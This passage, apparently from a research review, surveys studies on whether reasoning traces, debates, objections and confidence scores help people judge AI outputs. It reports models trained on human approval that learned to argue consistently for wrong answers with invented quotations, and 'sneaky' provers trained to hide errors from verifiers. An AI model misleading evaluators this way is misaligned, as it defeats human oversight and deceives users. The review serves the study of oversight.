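| What people saw | Knew the answer at once | Thought they might solve it with longer | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
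| One-sided justification | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation, presumably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own, while everyone else did worst without one. Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments for and against the AI's answer to people who aren't confident they can solve the problem. But among people who said they couldn't solve it, those who read the trace were slightly more accurate than those who read the arguments, and a slightly smaller share of the answers they accepted was wrong (43.9% versus 45.9%). Some of these groups probably include only a couple of dozen judgements, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful.

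After each answer, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. This order is close to the reverse of how much participants could learn from each text about how the model reached its answer. A different model had written the one-sided justifications after the fact, so they were not a record of how DeepSeek-R1 got its answer.

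When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The paper's percentages imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with about 45% of those with helpful ones. A confusing trace was therefore a modest warning sign, and readers seem to have acted on it. For summaries the gap was smaller, at roughly 53% against 48%. Summaries may remove this clue because they make both sound and unsound reasoning look tidy. This is a guess from small samples, and hard problems could produce both confusing traces and wrong answers. But it would explain how traces could help people even though few enjoyed reading them.

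### Finding a mistake in a short solution

People can be very good at finding mistakes when the reasoning is only a few lines long. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-5. The problems were school arithmetic, questions that combine several facts, and logic puzzles. The researchers kept 27 problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats. For nine of them, they planted one error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions.

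Fifty people, mostly recruited in university classes, looked at solutions, some correct and some altered. For each one, they picked the step they thought contained an error or said there was none. At the end, they chose their favourite format.

| Format | False alarms on sound solutions | Planted errors correctly located | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
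| Plain step-by-step text | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan first, then solve | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller subproblems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template, then filled in | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

The plan-then-solve format was the most popular, but people found far fewer errors in it than in plain step-by-step text. They picked the series of subproblems most often as the best format for critical evaluation (16 of the 50). That format produced the most false alarms, but it helped people locate real errors almost as well as plain text did. A plan may add sentences that sound organised but contain nothing to check, though the study doesn't test why the formats differed.

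The false-alarm figures need some caution because each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the gap between 7.7% and 19.2% is probably a difference of about three people. The gap in locating errors is much larger. Some comparisons are uneven because, on the factual questions, the researchers could plant errors in only two formats, the subproblems and the template. Plain text and plan-then-solve were tested on the same kinds of problem, so that comparison is fair.

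The solutions averaged only 3.79 steps, and every one had reached the right answer before the researchers altered it. Participants also knew they were looking for errors. Their task was closer to proofreading than to deciding whether to rely on an agent, since a faulty step doesn't show that the final answer is wrong.

Even with such short texts, readers often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Lim and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, and no format scored above 0.37. Readers without time to check every step may therefore not know which one to check.

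### Missing steps and a confident tone

Unlike a planted miscalculation, a missing step isn't on the page for the reader to find. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared omissions with errors that appear in the text, in a study of 800 online workers. Each person saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's explanation of why the behaviour in it was morally acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers started with sound explanations and altered some by leaving out an important premise, introducing a contradiction, or adding a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

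Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Explanation | Said it contained an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Premise left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
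| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

With a false-alarm rate of 15.5%, these rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for omissions. Here d′ measures how well readers spot flawed reasoning, not how well they spot wrong verdicts. The order fits the effort each check takes. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to notice a missing premise they have to know that it belongs there.

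People often leave out obvious premises, and Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have filled in the omissions themselves without regarding them as mistakes. However, omissions were also the most common kind of error that the researchers found in explanations from six models.

People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read a sound explanation (average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23), while those who noticed the error gave an average rating of 1.99. Missing the error may have kept trust high, or people who already agreed with the verdict may have read the reasons less carefully. The researchers didn't assign people to notice or miss errors, so their data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

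The researchers assigned the explanations a hedged tone, with words such as "might" and "perhaps", a neutral tone, or a confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious". The share of people who reported an error was 50.4% with the hedged tone, 47.0% with the neutral tone and 40.5% with the confident tone. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so asking people whether a confident explanation had made them trust the system more would have missed the effect.

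Park and colleagues take this to mean that confident wording makes people check less carefully. That may be right, and the effect was largest for omissions. But the averages seem to include the sound explanations, where any reported error is a false alarm. Some of the drop could therefore come from confident wording making people less inclined to report any error, real or not.

An omission is probably the most dangerous flaw for the parent with the aquarium question. If the agent never considered whether the two-year-old pays, its reasoning may contain no false sentence for the parent to catch. It would list three paying visitors, and every sum after that could be correct.

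### Why the results differ

*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a small study in computer security, found a much more favourable result. The task was to estimate how far one member of an online network would trust another, using the ratings that members had already given each other. Twenty volunteers with basic maths but no knowledge of this field answered 12 such questions. They saw each question twice, once on its own and once with a model's step-by-step reasoning. With the reasoning, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%.

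The volunteers could see all the data, so they could trace each step of the reasoning on the map. The reasoning could also teach them a method. One of the researchers' rules is that trust passed along a chain of people is only as strong as its weakest link. Someone who learns that rule from an explanation can apply it without having to trust the model.

The researchers also hid the model's final answer so that people would read the explanation carefully. Participants had to produce their own answer rather than accept or reject the model's, so the study is weak evidence about how well people catch wrong outputs. They could often have inferred the model's answer from its reasoning and given the same one. If the model was better at the task than novices, this would raise their scores regardless of whether they understood anything. Seeing every question twice may also have raised their scores.

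With those reservations, the four studies contradict each other less than their headline results do. Checking an output is worthwhile when it takes little effort and is likely to expose an error. Reasoning text can make checking easier or harder, and it can make an error more or less likely to be found.

Longer reasoning takes more effort to read, and a reader who gives up halfway gets only the impression that the model worked hard. The solutions in the study by Lim and colleagues had about four steps, but the trace for the exam integral runs to several hundred words. In it, the model derives a rule, checks whether the rule is always valid, derives it again, and finally considers how to format the letter A. An agent that has read a dozen web pages may write far more.

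Readers are more likely to catch an error if they can check each step, which depends on what they know and what information they have in front of them. Almost anyone can confirm that 12 times 4 is 48, but a non-mathematician will find a line of integration by parts no easier to check than the final answer, so seeing each line helps them little. The volunteers in the study by Wang and colleagues were also novices, but they had the map of ratings and a simple rule to check against.

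Suppose the agent lists the cost of four visits for two adults and one child, lists the lower cost of a family pass, and says the pass saves $85. The parent can easily check the subtraction but can't check the prices from the text, because a wrong price looks like a right one. They also may not think to ask whether the pass covers both adults. More reasoning from the agent would not necessarily help with either problem.

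None of the four studies tested an agent that used tools, and none gave people a realistic mix of mostly right outputs with occasional errors. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half the answers were wrong. People paid to find that many errors may well read more carefully than people who meet one error in twenty outputs.

### Training models to convince, or to be checked

The reasoning discussed so far has been whatever the model happened to write. Developers can also train models on how people react to their explanations, which can make the explanations more misleading or easier to check. The main experiments date from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's.

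A common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes highly rated outputs more likely. People can only reward what looks right to them, so they may reward convincing errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. For the programs, passing the two simplest tests stood in for human approval during training.

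The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each story question, with the story at hand. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run tests of their own. Training increased the share of outputs that people approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share that was actually correct barely moved. Acceptance of wrong outputs rose sharply:

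| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs. But the earlier model had often argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which made its mistakes easier to spot. The trained model argued consistently for one answer and invented quotations and statistics that people found convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few simple tests, which many of the wrong programs passed.

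This became a well-known result, but the training had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off after a few hundred words. In about 86 to 88% of cases, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

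Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two versions of the story task. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could read texts of that length, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. When they restored the cuts to the story but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement.

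Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or the training for the other tasks. The original finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands for the models they judged, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary training than it seemed. A model that couldn't find the right answer and was rewarded for arguments that sounded right got better at arguing for wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues think that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect usually is.

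Rewarding a model only for correct answers avoids the problem of persuasion, but it can make the model's reasoning harder to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way on school maths at OpenAI. The model got better at the problems, but it began to solve each one several times over, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

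The researchers then tried to train for solutions that are easy to check. They defined this with two conditions. A verifier should accept every right solution, which they call completeness, and reject every wrong one, which they call soundness. No real verifier achieves this, so the training only moves towards it, in repeated rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is right, using problems with known answers.
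2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. A new verifier trains on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and the process starts again.

As the verifiers got harder to fool, the helpful solutions also became easier for people to judge. By the end, the contractors judged them about as well as they had judged the solutions of the original, less capable model. This is encouraging because nobody had trained the prover on human reactions. The size of the verifier also mattered. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable with one ten times smaller than that. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate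 solutions that were hard to read.

In a pilot study with design flaws that the researchers acknowledge, people found the sneaky solutions harder to catch as training went on. The same procedure can therefore produce a model that is good at hiding its mistakes. The procedure also made the helpful model less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax and suggest that a model could avoid it by keeping its working separate from the explanation it gives the reader.

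Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a system with two small models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator turns the solver's work into a form that a verifier can check, and training penalises it for changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model doing both jobs, trained in a way similar to the earlier method, got 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that this model had no space to reason before writing its solution, which may account for some of the difference.

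The translated solutions became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could judge them more accurately. The translator only has to keep the solver's answer, not its steps, so a reader could use the translation to check the answer but not to find out how the solver got there.

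## Does it help to see the case against an output?

People agree with an output less readily when they also see the case against it. In several experiments, people who read both sides were right more often than people who read only one side's case. The benefit seems to depend on whether the objection contains something the reader can check. A bad objection can also lead people to reject a right answer, which is a drawback when the agent is usually right.

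### Why a one-sided case carries little information

A justification is evidence for an answer only if a wrong answer would be harder to justify. In terms of odds,

odds of being right after reading = odds before × (chance of such a text if the answer is right ÷ chance of such a text if it is wrong).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent is right 80% of the time and writes a convincing justification for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Reading a convincing justification then raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to about 82%. Now suppose a second model looks for a specific error in each answer and reports one in 70% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If it reports an error, the chance that the answer is right falls from 80% to about 22%; if it doesn't, the chance rises to about 93%. If the second model were instead told to object to every answer,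 readers could learn only from how good its objections were.

A lone advocate also chooses what to leave out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) examined cases in which people questioned a single AI advocate and then picked the wrong answer. In 74% of them, the person had failed to get the key evidence out of the advocate. Someone who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether none exists or the advocate is withholding it.

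### Three ways to present both sides

In the simplest design, one model writes both the case for an output and the case against it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a factual claim and ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, then asked it separately to explain why the claim was true and why it was false. The reader saw the two explanations side by side, with no overall verdict.

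In a debate, two copies of a model argue against each other. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A typical version goes like this:

1. Each copy gets one of two answers to defend.
2. Both write an argument at the same time.
3. In later rounds, each reads what the other has written and replies.
4. After about three rounds, a human judge reads the exchange and picks an answer.

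The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed a third design, "evaluative AI", which need not recommend anything. The system filters out unlikely options, then gives evidence for and against each remaining option the person chooses to examine before deciding. In a medical example from *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), the system would name diseases A and C as the most likely and give evidence for and against each, rather than announce that the patient has disease A. This design suits a choice between passes and day tickets better than it suits a finished report or a code change, where the agent has already made many choices.

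### Checking facts with both sides in view

Si and colleagues divided 80 people into five groups of 16. Each person judged whether 20 claims were true, and half were false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict in 78% of its one-sided explanations.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | d′ |
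|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. It counts agreement with ChatGPT's one-sided verdict as acceptance, even in the groups that didn't see that verdict.

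When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its one-sided explanation did worse than people with no help at all. Showing both sides fixed this, but made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right. The two values of d′ are almost identical, so the second side seems to have stopped people from leaning towards ChatGPT's verdict without making them better at telling when it was wrong. Average accuracy fell from 74% to roughly 69%. At these rates, showing both sides leads to more correct decisions than showing one only if the model is wrong more than about 40% of the time. Similarly, Palod and colleagues found that people who read both sides judged no more answers correctly than people who read the reasoning trace.

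In about 42% of the reasons people wrote for their decisions, they compared how convincing the two sides were. In another 27%, they noted that both sides supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side when asked to, which revealed the correct answer. Newer models probably do this less often.

One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT repeated that rank in its case for the claim and gave the correct rank, fifth, in its case against. Someone who doesn't follow baseball can see that the two texts conflict but can't tell which is right without looking it up.

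### Debates before human judges

Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The AI debaters had the full text and could quote from it, and software marked each quotation that matched the story. Twenty-one people made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single advocate. Half of them held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, and each person in the debate and single-advocate groups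 judged one exchange.

| Study | Accuracy with a single advocate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (60% with no help) | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

Debate did better than a single advocate in all three studies, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The researchers told the single advocate to defend the wrong answer about half the time. An agent normally argues for the answer it found, and if that answer is right 80% of the time, its one-sided case will mislead people less often than the advocates in these studies did. None of the studies compared debate with an agent like that.

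Carro and colleagues chose topics and participants so that about half of the people would start with a mistaken general belief. The percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people, and for a group that size, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Debate corrected misconceptions (p = 0.028), but it didn't make people reliable judges.

The quotations are probably a big reason why Khan and colleagues' scores were much higher. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In a separate test, an AI judge was less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct.

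Style can sway judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in one of four detective stories. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a common bias, for example by adding jargon, faulty logic or extra length. The rewrites moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may contain weaker tricks.

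Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is consistent with Khan and colleagues' study, where quotations were important, although people who look for evidence may simply be better at the task.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Tests of evaluative AI have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues found that participants made more accurate decisions when shown evidence for and against each option than when given a recommendation. Participants also relied less on the AI, with a small increase in underreliance. According to Kornowicz, the task was to sort houses into low, medium and high prices using six features.

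In Kornowicz's own experiment, people estimated how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. People in the evaluative group could click one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against. Their estimates were not significantly better, and they engaged little with the evidence. In Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment, a group that explored the evidence without a recommendation also did no better. Letting people choose what to examine keeps them in control, but many may examine very little.

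### What a useful objection contains

Suppose the agent tells the parent that annual passes would save $85. A useful objection would be: "The day-ticket total includes a ticket for the two-year-old, but the aquarium's price page lists children that age as free. Without that ticket, the saving is smaller." From this, the parent learns which step in the sum to check, where to check it, and how the answer would change. If the agent hadn't counted the two-year-old, the parent could see at once that the objection was wrong.

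An empty objection would be that prices may change and the family might visit less often than planned. Both points are true, but they would apply equally to a correct figure. They might help the parent decide whether to buy passes at all, but they don't show whether the agent did the sum correctly.

A rival answer isn't an objection either. If the agent wrote that the saving was either $85 or $40, the parent would have no way to choose between them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested something similar on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy when the model was right, but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong.

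In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to write criticisms of code. These critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also invented some. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. Unlike these reviewers, a person who can't read code can't test whether a reported bug is real.

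### When objections do harm

Invented objections can persuade people to give up right answers. In some of Rahman and colleagues' single-advocate sessions, the AI argued against the view the person already held. When the AI was right, 75% of people changed to the right answer (83 sessions), and when it was wrong, 51% gave up a right answer (140 sessions). If objections worked equally well against an agent's outputs, attaching one to each of 100 outputs would lead people to reject about 15 of 20 wrong outputs and 41 of 80 right ones.

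*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that AI counterarguments could reverse people's judgements even on moral dilemmas with no correct answer. People were more likely to change their minds when they were unsure.

One option is to present both sides. In Rahman and colleagues' study, between 12% and 20% of initially right answers became wrong after a debate, depending on how confident people had been, compared with between 27% and 41% after a single advocate. Another option is to show objections only when they seem necessary. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant that gave counterarguments to people who reported high trust in it and supporting arguments to people who reported low trust. With 30 people in each group, the adjustment lowered overreliance at high trust from 56.4% to 42.4% and underreliance at low trust from 65.1% to 44.4%. But this approach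 requires a measure of how much the person trusts the assistant, and high trust in a good agent may be justified.

Giving both sides equal space can also make a settled question look open. One claim in Si and colleagues' study was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. This was true, but ChatGPT still argued against it, counting proposed missions as visits and treating Neptune's 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". A careful reader would dismiss this, but someone skimming might see two paragraphs of similar length and conclude that the evidence was mixed. The obvious remedy is to let the model report that it found no serious problem. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges rate each side's evidence, logic and replies before deciding, as some courts and debating competitions do, but haven't tested this.

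Reading both sides also takes time. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more effort and recommends it for medium- or high-stakes decisions when the person has time to explore. Rahman and colleagues' tasks took about 11 minutes each, which is $5.50 of time at the parent's $30 an hour. With the same one-in-five chance of a $100 mistake as before, a debate would be worth reading only if it exposed the mistake more than about 28% of the time.

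Criticism can sometimes save time, however. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people took 22.4 minutes to answer English exam questions themselves, but 15.5 minutes to assess criticism of earlier criticism. For the aquarium passes, an objection about the two-year-old's ticket would take a few seconds to read and perhaps three minutes to check on the price page. Carro and colleagues found that having a second AI read the debate for the person was unreliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not quite statistically significant.

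## Do confidence scores and highlighted words help?

A confidence score is quick to read, and it can point people to the outputs worth checking if it tends to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. But there is little evidence that people use these scores well, and Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from displaying them. The evidence for highlighting uncertain words is similarly weak, though it did help programmers in a small study when the highlights marked code they were likely to change.

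### Where the figure comes from

A developer can take a confidence figure from the probabilities a model calculates for each token. If the question is multiple choice and the model gives "B" a probability of 0.9, the figure is 90%. A developer can also ask the model how sure it is, in which case the model generates the figure the same way it generates any other text. A third method is to run the task several times and count how often the answers agree. If an agent works out the aquarium saving ten times and gets $85 in eight of them, the figure is 80%.

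Repeating the task ten times costs about ten times as much, and it doesn't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the agent charges the two-year-old for a ticket in all ten runs, they will all give the same wrong saving. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a related check in its Decision Index. It rewords a question or reorders the options, and gives the model no marks if its preferred answer changes.

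### Calibration

Confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right, so that 70% of the outputs marked "70%" are right. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 outputs right and marks them like this (the numbers are invented):

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 45% | 20 | 9 | 11 |

These figures are perfectly calibrated and useful. Someone who checks only the 40 outputs marked 70% or 45% will see 17 of the 20 errors. If the agent marked all 100 outputs "80%", the figures would still be calibrated, but they wouldn't help anyone find the errors. If it marked the three groups 99%, 95% and 90%, it would be badly overconfident, but the lowest figures would still be on the riskiest outputs.

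Overconfident scores harm people who have only one output, because they can't compare it with others. The parent's ten-minute check costs $5 and catches half of all mistakes, so with $100 at stake, it is worth doing only if the chance of a mistake is above 10%. A parent who sees a confidence score of 70% would check, but one who sees 95% on the same output would skip the check, even though 30% of outputs of that kind are wrong.

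Artificial Analysis scores probabilities with a formula that rewards honest ones:

score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²),

where p is the probability that the model gives its chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer earns about 5 points at 95% confidence and 32 at 60%, while a right one earns almost 100 and 92. On average, a model scores best by giving its true chance of being right. The company can measure this for "decision models", which choose from a fixed list and give every option a probability. A report or a booking doesn't come with such a list.

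### Likely words and true claims

A token can be almost certain to come next even when the claim it completes is false. Suppose the agent has written "Day tickets cost $285 and passes cost $200, so the family saves $". The next token is almost certain to be "85", because it follows from the earlier numbers. If the $285 includes a ticket the toddler doesn't need, the saving is wrong, but the probability of "85" stays close to 100%.

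True statements can also contain improbable words. A model that has three equally good ways to begin a sentence may give each a probability of about a third, even if all three lead to the same true claim. Multiplying the word probabilities doesn't help, because the result is the chance of that exact wording, not the chance that the claim is true. For ten words at 90% each, the result is about 35%.

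On long tasks, even an accurate confidence score for each step can mislead. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each right 98% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. To reach 95% for the whole task, it would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Agents do recover from some errors, such as a click on the wrong link, so the true chance of success may be higher. Still, a screen that shows 98% beside every step could easily give the parent too much confidence in the answer.

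### Probabilities or explanations?

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with written explanations. In one study, 100 students each attempted ten visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. One group of 20 saw answers and explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another saw answers from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, with its probability for each option. In both groups, the AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four.

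When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations rejected its answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 judgements (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for people who saw probabilities. Cohen and colleagues report that the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = .055), so this is not strong evidence for showing the probability alone. An early version of their paper was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, but they have since dropped that title.

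The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers picked each group's puzzles to suit its model, so the two groups faced different mistakes, and one set may have been easier to spot. The list of probabilities also gave people a second choice to try if they doubted the first. People with explanations accepted more of the right answers, and if these rates held generally, explanations would lead to more correct decisions than probabilities whenever the AI was right more than about 72% of the time.

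A second study, with 80 students and law-school admission questions, gave the opposite result. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers and was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
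| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the logic questions, people with the AI's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group. The quality of the confidence scores, which nobody had calibrated, probably explains part of this. DCNet's probabilities came from its internal scores and were often spread over several options. ChatGPT-5's were the figures it wrote when asked how confident it was, and they were often very high for wrong answers.

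The explanations differed too. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the best option in three or four lines. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options, which may have let readers compare the AI's choice with the alternatives. Cohen and colleagues add that words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one. Because the studies differed in so many ways, we can't tell which difference mattered.

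The puzzle data do suggest that people failed to use some of the useful information in the probabilities. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if a program had accepted DCNet's answer whenever its top two probabilities were more than ten percentage points apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The calculation covers only 20 people's answers to ten puzzles, but it suggests that a product might do better to use the probabilities to decide which outputs need a person's attention than to show them beside every answer.

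### Confidence in the wording

When people have no confidence score, they judge confidence from the text. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left it about the same, at 48.8%, but raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

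*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. After reading the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve the answers. The researchers then used results from a second experiment to estimate what would happen if the type of explanation matched the model's confidence. For all three models tested, people's confidence came closer to the true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was still generally less well calibrated than the models' own.

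There is good reason to try confidence scores and highlighted words, because a persuasive explanation helps only when the AI's answer is right. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations raised the accuracy of 257 medical students' diagnoses by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

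Bansal and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2020. Their system explained only its top answer when its confidence was high, and its top two otherwise. This didn't clearly improve overall accuracy. One reason, they suggest, is that people still had to catch the model's confident mistakes, which no display of confidence can reveal.

### Highlighted words and standing warnings

Highlighting applies the same idea to parts of an output, to show the reader where to look. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested it with 30 programmers using an AI code-completion tool. They worked with no highlights, with the lowest-probability tokens highlighted, and with highlights on the tokens that a separate model predicted a programmer would edit. Highlighting likely edits made the programmers faster and their edits more targeted. Highlighting improbable tokens was no better than no highlighting,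 perhaps because an unusual variable name can still work. Participants also wanted to know why the tool had highlighted something, so that they could find the fault.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a much larger test with 400 people in the United States. Each person answered two logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice. A control group saw the plain advice, and the other groups saw one of these versions:

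- a disclaimer under the advice, the same every time, that reminded people to verify it;
- highlights on improbable tokens, in red if the probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was below about 61%;
- an implicit answer, which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion.

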